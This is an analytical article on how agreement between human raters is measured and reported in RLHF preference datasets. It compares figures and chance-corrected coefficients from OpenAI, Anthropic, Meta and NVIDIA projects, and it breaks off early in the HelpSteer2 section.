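# Agreement between human raters in RLHF preference datasets: the published figures and how far they can be compared

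## What an agreement figure measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives one intuition for why the method works: telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one.

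A preference dataset is made up of comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and says which answer is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI used comparisons to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Labelers, the people paid to make comparisons, first read a post with two summaries and pick the better one. The researchers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number as a score. Training pushes the preferred summary's score above the rejected one's, and the gap between the scores predicts the labelers' choice. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88% that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring summary. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward writing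 summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

The labelers' task varies by project. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, had labelers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Other projects use a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice, and notes that developers still reduce such grades to a plain "this one is better" before they train the reward model.

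### Why projects report agreement

A comparison has no answer key, so a project can check a labeler's choice only by seeing whether a second person makes the same one.

Checking labelers' agreement with researchers matters because the reward model learns what the labelers reward, which may differ from what the researchers intended. When choosing among four texts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Their summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps in part because some labelers looked for copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers more closely, tracked each labeler's agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the lowest performers.

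Agreement also affects how many labels to buy. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, and drew about 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. Researchers can measure agreement only on such an overlap, where more than one person rated the same items. The agreement rates people usually quote from such overlaps range from about 60% to 77%, close enough to look like repeated measurements of the same thing.

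### Percent agreement

Percent agreement between two raters is the share of comparisons to which both gave the same label. If two people label the same 200 comparisons and match on 146, their agreement is 73%.

Researchers decide what counts as the same label. When one person answers "A much better" on a graded scale and another answers "A slightly better", they agree if only the direction counts but disagree if the grade counts too. How researchers treat ties can also change the agreement figure considerably. Stiennon and colleagues counted only the direction and dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent.

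With more than two raters, the usual measure is the share of agreeing pairs. Suppose *r* people rate an item and *r*<sub>k</sub> of them choose option *k*. The agreement on that item is then

Σ<sub>k</sub> *r*<sub>k</sub>(*r*<sub>k</sub> − 1) / [*r*(*r* − 1)],

and the figure for the dataset is the average over items, a formula that Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, takes from earlier work on multiple raters. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, express the same quantity as a probability: pick a question at random, pick two different people who rated it, and ask how often their votes match. Their example is an item on which three people vote A, A and B. The three raters form three pairs, only one pair agrees, and so the agreement is 1/3.

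That result is lower than many readers would guess, since two of the three people voted the same way. Three raters choosing between two answers can never score zero on an item, because at least two of them must agree. Each item scores either 1 or 1/3, so an average of 73% means that the raters were unanimous on about 60% of items and split two to one on the other 40%. For the same votes, the average share of raters siding with the majority would be 86.5%.

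All of this assumes that people judge separately. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement among the researchers on the summarization project rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other.

### Whose labels the figure compares

Labeler-labeler agreement compares the labels of two people who do the same job under the same instructions. It indicates how much the training labels would change if a different labeler had judged each comparison. It does not guarantee that the labels match the project's aims, since two labelers who take the same shortcut will agree and may both miss what the researchers wanted.

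Labeler-researcher agreement measures how well the hired labelers apply the researchers' standard. Researcher-researcher agreement measures how much the researchers themselves agree on that standard, which gives a benchmark for the labelers. If the researchers differ from each other on a quarter of the comparisons, a labeler who differs from one of them equally often may be doing the job properly.

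A fourth kind of figure compares a rater with the modal label, the label that most of an item's raters gave. These figures tend to be higher. On comparisons with enough shared labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the modal label of three labelers did so 77% of the time, because pooling three votes cancels some individual errors. The rise can be much larger when the rater's own vote helps determine the modal label. In the A, A, B example, two of the three raters match the modal label, although only one pair in three agrees. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, with ties counted as a separate label, Zheng and colleagues report 63% agreement between two experts and 81% between an expert and the experts' majority.

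The last kind compares a rater's choices with the same rater's later choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's stored memories of them, and had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of what looks like disagreement between people can therefore come from individual raters' inconsistency. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least five points on the overall rate, and the participants judged answers to their own questions, which labelers ordinarily don't do.

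*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined a looser form of self-consistency, across similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of preference scores, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. This figure cannot be compared with a percent agreement, because the items were only similar and a score can change without changing which response the annotator prefers. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list reasons to expect this kind of instability, including fatigue, question order, and people's tendency to form a preference only when asked for one.

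Papers often report these quantities side by side with little to distinguish them. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and their held-out labelers 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cite 73% from the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, but that figure is for agreement between researchers on a different task. The summarization project also reports 77%, but for agreement between labelers and researchers, so its similarity to the held-out labelers' figure is a coincidence. The margins of error also follow different conventions. Stiennon and colleagues give one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, so the summarization project's 73% ± 4% is considerably less certain than it looks beside the InstructGPT figures.

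### Chance levels

Two raters who choose at random among *q* equally likely options will agree with probability 1/*q*. Chance agreement is therefore 50% for a choice between two answers, 33% when a tie is a third option, and 25% for a choice among four.

The rule holds only if raters use all the options equally often. This is usually roughly true for two answers, because researchers can randomize which one appears as A, but randomizing the order doesn't equalize how often raters choose a tie. If two raters each choose A on 45% of items, B on 45% and a tie on 10%, their chance level is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10², or about 42%, well above the one third that the rule gives for three options.

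### Chance-corrected coefficients

A chance-corrected coefficient restates agreement as a share of the room above chance. The general form is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which gives 0 at the chance level, 1 at perfect agreement, and a negative value when raters agree less often than chance would have them. The common coefficients differ in how they work out the expected agreement and in whether a near miss earns partial credit.

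- Cohen's kappa computes expected agreement from how often each of the two raters used each label, and treats every mismatch alike.
- Weighted kappa gives partial credit on an ordered scale, with more credit for labels that lie closer together.
- Gwet's AC2 also gives partial credit, but it computes expected agreement from the raters' pooled use of the labels, in such a way that the expected agreement falls when the ratings crowd into a few labels. Its unweighted form is AC1.

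Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two raters choose different points on the scale. With the common quadratic weights on a five-point scale, "A much better" and "A slightly better" get 94% of full credit. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" still get 75%, although the two raters chose opposite answers. Expected agreement uses the same weights and also rises, so kappa is not necessarily high, but it measures something different from the percentage of matching choices. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses quadratically weighted kappa for two datasets in which several people rated each comparison.

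The possible gap between a coefficient and the percentage agreement depends on how the labels are distributed. An extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. But the agreement expected by chance, given how often each accepted a pair, was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

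Different coefficients can also give different values for the same ratings. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* gives an example in which two clinicians sorted 100 patients into three types of back pain and agreed on 65. The expected agreement is 48% under kappa and 26% under AC1, so kappa is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.53. A kappa from one project is therefore not directly comparable with an AC1 from another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the verbal grades commonly used for kappa do not apply to AC1.

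For balanced labels the difficulty disappears. When both raters use each option equally often, expected agreement is 1/*q* under kappa and AC1 alike. For two options the formula reduces to twice the agreement minus one, as Gwet shows for kappa. An agreement of 73% on balanced two-way choices thus corresponds to a kappa of 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. The raters covered 23 of the 50 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. The same arithmetic for other cases gives:

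| Percent agreement | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The conversion changes how some well-known figures compare. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, while researchers on the later summarization project agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two. If the labels were balanced in both cases, the coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

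## Small samples labeled twice: OpenAI's summarization work, InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH data

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's early RLHF projects, most comparisons had only one labeler each. The agreement figures therefore come from the few comparisons that more than one labeler judged, or from a sample that the researchers labeled themselves. These figures depend on how hard the comparisons were and on how each project recruited, trained and dismissed its labelers.

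### Four-way choices and low agreement

Ziegler and colleagues worked on four tasks. In two, a model continued a book excerpt, and labelers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the other two, labelers picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. Showing four texts at once let labelers compare several candidates after reading the source once. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them, partly because two good labelers would often use the scale differently and partly because scores drifted as labelers got used to a changing model.

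The labelers were freelancers supplied by Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and learned each task from short instructions and a set of examples that the researchers had labeled. For quality control, Scale had a few trusted labelers build a set of benchmark questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these with the freelancers' real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The benchmark probably leans toward clearer cases, since it excluded questions that divided the trusted labelers. The researchers also retrained the reward model as labels arrived, so some of a poor worker's labels could already be in use by the time Scale identified that worker.

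Five different labelers answered 5% of the questions. That is a small share of the questions but, at five answers each, about a fifth of all the labels. After data collection had ended, the researchers drew 100 of these questions, using only texts from the model as it was before RLHF, and two of them labeled each one. An appendix gives the results for two of the tasks:

| Pair of raters | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
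|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

These results conflict with the paper's main text, where Ziegler and colleagues say the researchers agreed with the labelers 38% and 46% of the time. The appendix gives those two figures as the rates of agreement between labelers. The most likely explanation is that the main text takes its figures from the wrong row, because the appendix names each kind of pair and gives a margin of error for it. In both versions, labelers and researchers picked the same text less than half the time.

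If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with the researchers somewhat more often than with each other on happy continuations, but less often on Reddit summaries. The Reddit result is what one would expect if the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not, and the final evaluation of the trained models fits that reading. On 96% of Reddit posts, a majority of three labelers preferred the trained model's summary, usually copied from the post, to the human-written one. The researchers concluded that the labelers were not evaluating the quality the researchers had in mind. The agreement figures alone are weaker evidence, since the gap between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half times its standard error.

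The researchers' own agreement rate of about 60% needs a different explanation, because they knew what they wanted. Ziegler and colleagues point out that many of the texts were similar, and that each of the four summaries often had some defect. Two careful people may disagree about whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence. Such honest disagreement makes careless labelers hard to spot. The researchers suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead of ranking summaries, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that both problems are real.

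### Training labelers to match the researchers

For the next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues redesigned the labeling process to increase labelers' agreement with the researchers. They switched from collecting labels continuously to sending labelers large batches. Before writing any instructions, they did many comparisons themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then wrote instructions that listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. In the instructions, they also warned that no fixed rule settled the trade-offs between these qualities and that labelers would have to learn how to make them through practice and feedback.

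The main group of labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Everyone began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labelers who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers' choices.

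Before comparing two summaries for the dataset, a labeler wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post. This step brought out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeler then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

The 10 to 20% of questions from the shared pool gave the researchers a rough measure of each labeler's quality and examples of disagreement to show labelers as feedback. The researchers also labeled comparisons from time to time, which gave them an agreement rate with each labeler. They used these rates to set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which the labeler's choices should match theirs 80% of the time on average. When choosing between reward models, they tested the models only on labels above these thresholds.

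Throughout the project, labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, attend office hours, and sometimes talk to the researchers by video.

This procedure raises labeler-researcher agreement by design, so the figures are a poor guide to how often two ordinary Reddit readers would prefer the same summary. Labelers may also have discussed some comparisons in the chat room before judging them. The published account contains no information on how often that affected the shared pool.

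The researchers checked whether the labelers' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between a human-written summary and one from a supervised model, which had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The share of labelers preferring each stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the team's overall preferences were stable, though who agreed with whom could have changed without affecting the average.

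### The summarization figures

Stiennon and colleagues report at least nine agreement figures, which differ in the raters and in the comparisons:

| Pair of raters | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Two summaries from the same small supervised model | 77 ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same small supervised model | 73 ± 4% |
| Labeler and researcher | Reward model's training data | 73 ± 3% |
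| Two labelers | Reward model's training data | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Final evaluation against human-written summaries | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | Final evaluation against human-written summaries | 73 ± 2% |
| Labeler and researcher | Range from hardest comparisons and weakest labelers to easiest comparisons and best labelers | about 65% to 85% |
| Two researchers | Range from hardest to easiest comparisons | about 65% to 80% |
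| Two researchers | Comparisons they had discussed with each other | about 95% |

All of these figures come from choices between two summaries, so chance agreement is 50%. The researchers say they excluded indifferent judgments when calculating labeler-researcher agreement, and they presumably did the same for the other pairs of raters. They do not report how many comparisons this removed.

The first two rows are the best known because they appear in the main text. They show labelers agreeing with the researchers 4 points more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the data are too thin to show that labelers agreed more often. A margin as wide as ±4% suggests only about 120 comparisons. The researchers claim only that labelers agreed with them nearly as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

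They chose this subset because it had the most labels from researchers, and it may not resemble the rest of the data. Across the training data as a whole, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 ± 3% of the time. That estimate weights each labeler by the number of comparisons they did, so it approximates the chance that a label drawn at random from the dataset matches a researcher's choice. This makes it a better single measure of the summarization dataset's quality than the 77% figure.

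The range from 65% to 85% reflects both the difficulty of the comparisons and the proficiency of the labelers, since the low end comes from the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same RLHF model, and the easiest were between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one. The researchers' agreement with one another rose from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, so difficulty could account for most of the range among labelers as well.

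The average of 73% therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard comparisons. The researchers had no systematic plan for that mix, and write that they chose which models' summaries to include according to what seemed best at the time. The data for their first reward model included 5,404 comparisons of a model's summary with a human-written one and 5,386 comparisons of two summaries from the same model. Later batches added summaries from newer models. A different selection with the same labelers could have produced an average several points higher or lower.

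Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labelers who agreed with them less did not improve the reward model, and their attempts at filtering generally made it less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to drop. A plausible reason is that a labeler who matches the researchers 65% of the time still provides some information, and dropping their labels loses it. The researchers had already dismissed their weakest labelers, so the experiment tested further filtering of a selected group and does not show what would have happened without any selection.

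### Screening and ranking in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to general requests. Most of the prompts used to train their reward model came from OpenAI's customers, with tasks including fiction, brainstorming, question answering and classification. Labelers had to infer what the user wanted without being able to ask. They could skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, which probably removed some of the cases they would have disagreed on most.

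The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and selected them with a four-part screening test:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
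- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers wanted labelers to agree with them 75% of the time on the first two parts of the hiring test and to get a grade of 6 on the third. These were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective, so a labeler could be hired with a lower score. The 75% figure does not measure the labels in the dataset.

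For the main task, a labeler first gave each answer its own overall grade from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked the four to nine answers from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The researchers dropped these ties when they split the rankings into comparisons to train the reward model.

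As on the summarization project, a single person judged most of the comparisons, in this case to save money. From the comparisons that more than one person judged, Ouyang and colleagues calculated that the screened training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. To test whether people the model had not learned from would also like its outputs, they hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

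### Gaps in the InstructGPT calculation

Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these percentages, though the decimal place and narrow margins make them look like the most precise in the early literature. They repeat both figures in the main text of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but add no detail there.

Agreement between two rankings can be measured in several ways. Suppose two labelers rank the same five answers identically, except that the third and fourth are swapped. They agree on nine of the ten pairs, or 90%. They also agree on the best answer, but not on the full ranking. Two labelers ranking at random would agree on 50% of pairs, on the best answer 20% of the time, and on the full ranking less than 1% of the time. The 72.6% is most naturally read as agreement by pairs, though this is an inference, because the reward model is trained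 on pairs and Ouyang and colleagues set their figures beside one from the summarization project.

The treatment of ties is also unknown. The researchers dropped ties when they trained the reward model, but they may have handled them differently when they measured agreement. They could have excluded every pair that either labeler had tied, or counted two ties as a match and a single tie as a mismatch. Because the interface encouraged ties, this choice could change the agreement figure considerably.

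It is also unclear which prompts the labelers had in common, how many people ranked each one, or whether the two groups of labelers ranked the same prompts. The amount of data can be roughly estimated from the margins. If all pairs of answers were independent, a 95% margin of ± 1.5% would correspond to about 3,400 pairs, and one of ± 1.3% to about 4,000. At ten pairs per ranking, that is about 340 and 400 prompts that two people had ranked. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, however, because a labeler who puts an unusual answer first changes several pairs at once. Ouyang and colleagues found the comparisons within a prompt so closely related that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. If they calculated the margins of the agreement figures without allowing for the dependence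 between pairs, the true margins are wider.

The instructions also differed between phases of the project. Labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. Given a request for something dangerous, a labeler could correctly prefer the compliant answer under the first rule and the refusal under the second. Ouyang and colleagues do not say which rule applied to either of their agreement figures.

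### Why held-out labelers may have agreed more

Surprisingly, the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. If the published margins are right, the 4.7-point gap is too large to attribute to sampling error. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it, and any explanation would be conjecture.

The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons. They produced no training data, so their labels presumably came from evaluating models. The training comparisons were mostly between answers from supervised models, which may often have been close in quality, while the evaluations included models that were far apart in quality. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. If two labelers independently chose InstructGPT on a random 85% of prompts, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of them. Comparisons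 like these could raise an agreement figure even if the two groups of labelers did not differ.

The instructions might also have contributed. Labelers in the final evaluations had specific rules for when to prefer a more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, and were told to mark answers as tied when it was unclear which would do more harm. Such rules could bring people's choices closer together. The instructions for training data changed during the project, so two training labelers who ranked the same prompt months apart might have followed different versions.

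Selection is a third possible explanation. The screening test rewarded both agreement with the researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, and the researchers wanted a team that could recognize such content across many groups. Labelers chosen this way might notice more considerations in each answer and weigh them differently from one another, while unscreened labelers might rely more on obvious features such as length or fluency. No published result tests this, and the two figures don't show that screening lowers agreement or that unscreened labelers do better work.

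### Crowdworkers chosen for their writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

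For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They expected a large and varied dataset collected this way to be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

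Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork. At first, about 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations, judged how sophisticated and varied they were, and listed the people they wanted to keep working with. They reasoned that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would tend to judge the replies better. They did not select workers by how well they agreed with the researchers or with each other.

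Many labeling projects check each labeler's answers against trusted answers and against those of other labelers. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do with open-ended conversations. They had crowdworkers review one another's conversations and rate each pair of replies, but agreement between the worker who wrote a conversation and its reviewer turned out to be a poor guide to quality. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement would have penalized the conversations the project most wanted. The models also changed frequently, so scores from different weeks were not comparable. The researchers then tried judging workers by their performance as reviewers, but this did not match the researchers' own impressions of the same workers' conversations.

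The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply. Workers who found two replies about equally good, or equally bad, were to choose a button near the middle, but even these buttons slightly favored one reply. Bai and colleagues left comparisons with this weakest preference out of the dataset and treated all the others alike. The summarization project also removed indifferent judgments, but this exclusion is stricter because it removes workers' slight preferences too.

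### What the 63% figure compares

Bai and colleagues report an average labeler-researcher agreement of about 63%, which they call poor compared with the results of the summarization and InstructGPT projects. After the data had been collected, Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from the test set and checked how often their choices matched the crowdworkers'. People often misread the figure as the rate at which two HH crowdworkers chose the same reply. The crowdworkers' reviews of one another's conversations must have produced some labeler-labeler data, but the researchers did not publish a percentage from it.

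The sample has only 320 comparisons. If they are independent, the standard error is about 2.7 points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the sample had an unusual number of hard comparisons, which would fit that lower accuracy, agreement across the whole dataset would be somewhat higher.

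The corresponding figure from the summarization project is 73 ± 3%, the agreement between labelers and researchers in the training data. The InstructGPT figures of 72.6% and 77.3% are for agreement among labelers, so they are the wrong benchmark for the 63%, although Bai and colleagues mention that project too. If labels are balanced between the two replies, 63% agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.26. The coefficient was almost the same, 0.25, for agreement between researchers and labelers on the happiest of four continuations, based on the appendix's version of the figures from Ziegler and colleagues.

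Several features of the HH procedure make a low figure likely. The crowdworkers had not trained on the researchers' choices, and nobody had dismissed them for disagreeing. They were also judging replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had hoped to get, while a researcher reading the conversation later had to guess. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from information that only the crowdworker had, and in those cases the crowdworker's choice could be the better label.

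In other cases the researchers probably had better reasons for their choices. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. If many crowdworkers were impressed by the same invented links, they would agree with each other but disagree with a researcher who had checked them. Agreement between crowdworkers could then be well above 63%.

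Agreement between two crowdworkers could also be lower. Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, and that crowdworkers and researchers make errors independently, at a rate that is the same for every comparison. The chance-corrected agreement between two people is then the product of their accuracy scores, where a person's score is twice their probability of a right answer, minus one. If Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did on summaries, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.46, and each researcher's score is √0.46, or about 0.68. Chance-corrected agreement between researchers and crowdworkers was 0.26, so each crowdworker's score is 0.26 / 0.68, or about 0.38. Two crowdworkers would then have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.38², or about 0.15, which corresponds to 57% agreement.

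The assumptions are crude, and the 73% comes from a different task. But the calculation shows that agreement between crowdworkers could be several points below 63% if their errors were independent, or above 63% if they shared preferences that the researchers did not. The published HH figures are not enough to determine which was the case.

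## Coefficients instead of percentages: Llama 2 and HelpSteer

Meta and NVIDIA reported agreement on their preference projects as chance-corrected coefficients, which are zero when raters agree only as often as chance predicts. A coefficient of 0.55 therefore does not necessarily mean worse agreement than the 73% from OpenAI's summarization work. Comparing the two requires a conversion, which depends on what counts as a match and how often raters used each label. For NVIDIA's datasets, it also matters which ratings the researchers kept.

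### Llama 2's helpfulness evaluation

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) compared its chat models with rivals on about 4,000 prompts, some single questions and some longer conversations. Three people judged each pair of answers, one from a Llama 2 model and one from a rival. They saw the two side by side in random order and chose one of seven labels, from "A is much better" through "About the same" to "B is much better".

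Gwet's AC2 for these ratings ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the raters were comparing. The researchers chose this coefficient because they found it the most stable across kinds of measurement. Earlier trials with five raters per pair gave much the same agreement. This is expected, because extra raters make the estimate more precise but don't change how often any two of them agree.

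AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, but the researchers do not say which weights they used. The table converts the two ends of their range under four ways of counting agreement, on the assumption that raters use every label equally often:

| What counts as agreement | Chance level | Coefficient of 0.37 | Coefficient of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer preferred, ties excluded | 50% | 69% | 78% |
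| Same choice among A, B and a tie | 33% | 58% | 70% |
| Same choice among all seven labels | 14% | 46% | 61% |
| Average partial credit on seven labels, quadratic weights | 78% | 86% | 90% |

The last row is closest to what AC2 measures, if the weights were quadratic. It gives a share of credit, which can't be converted into how often two raters preferred the same answer. The first row would put Llama 2's raters level with OpenAI's labelers, and the second would put most of Llama 2's range below them. Choosing between these readings would require the individual ratings.

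### Close contests and clear winners

The coefficients were lowest when the two models were closely matched. For example, the largest Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. The coefficients were highest when one model was clearly better, such as when a mid-sized Llama 2 model beat Falcon, an open model, on more than 75% of prompts.

Touvron and colleagues expect modest agreement on a task as subjective as judging helpfulness. In discussing their reward model, they explain that people comparing similar answers rely on personal judgment and small details, which makes their preferences harder to predict. OpenAI's researchers also agreed with one another less often on the harder comparisons of summaries.

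The formula may also widen the gap. Suppose two raters agree on 60% of comparisons, choosing between A, B and a tie. If they use each label a third of the time, kappa and AC1 (the unweighted form of AC2) are both 0.40. If the contest is one-sided and they choose A on 75% of comparisons, a tie on 15% and B on 10%, AC1 is 0.50 and kappa is 0.01. Kappa is so low because raters who picked labels at random in those proportions would already agree 59.5% of the time. AC1 and AC2 attribute much less of the agreement to chance when one label dominates, so some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.55 could come from one-sided results, even if raters agreed no more often.

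### The safety figure

The safety evaluation produced much higher coefficients. Three people rated each answer on its own, using about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies and a scale from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). The coefficient ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's answers, which the researchers consider high agreement.

This figure does not measure agreement on preferences, because the raters were not choosing between answers. It also depends heavily on how rare violations are. If two raters each flagged 5% of answers as unsafe at random, without reading them, they would match on 90.5% of answers, and AC1 would be about 0.90. If they each flagged 20%, they would match on 68%, and AC1 would be 0.53. Kappa would be 0 in both cases.

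Touvron and colleagues found lower coefficients for models that often broke the safety rules, such as Vicuna, and higher ones for models that rarely did. Harder judgments could explain this difference, but so could the formula alone. The raters may have agreed very well, but a coefficient of 0.92 is weak evidence of that when nearly all the answers are safe.

### No figure for Llama 2's training comparisons

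All of these numbers come from evaluating finished models. The reward models were trained on a separate collection of more than 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, a labeler wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers, with no option for a tie, and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure".

Touvron and colleagues publish no agreement figure for this data, saying only that labelers agreed more often when the two answers were more distinct. Agreement probably fell as the project went on, because the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply as the models improved. The later batches were also the largest, with 249,356 comparisons in the last batch and 5,561 in the first.

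One of Meta's four hiring tests measured applicants' agreement with its own staff. Applicants graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of them. Like OpenAI's screening target for InstructGPT, this threshold does not measure agreement in the dataset itself.

### HelpSteer: one rater per answer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets began with ratings of single answers and later added comparisons. For the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 contractors rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer independently of the other answers to the same prompt. The researchers preferred this to comparisons because the number of possible pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of answers to rate.

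Only one person rated each answer, so the dataset has no agreement figure. At least two people reviewed every rating afterwards, but they were checking an existing rating rather than rating the answer independently.

The *HelpSteer* paper reports one agreement coefficient, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters and gives no partial credit for near matches. This figure comes from a small evaluation of trained models and does not describe the HelpSteer data. In that evaluation, 12 volunteers with a background in computing or a related field ranked three models' answers to 80 prompts, with three volunteers per prompt. The researchers do not explain what they counted as a match. A kappa of 0.383 corresponds to about 59% agreement if a match meant giving an answer the same rank, or about 69% if it meant preferring the same answer within a pair and choices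 were balanced.

### HelpSteer2: agreement on single answers

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and the 0-to-4 scale but had at least three people rate each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer. The average was 3.41 raters per answer, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the extra raters. Each rater scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which the researchers thought would make the scores better calibrated.

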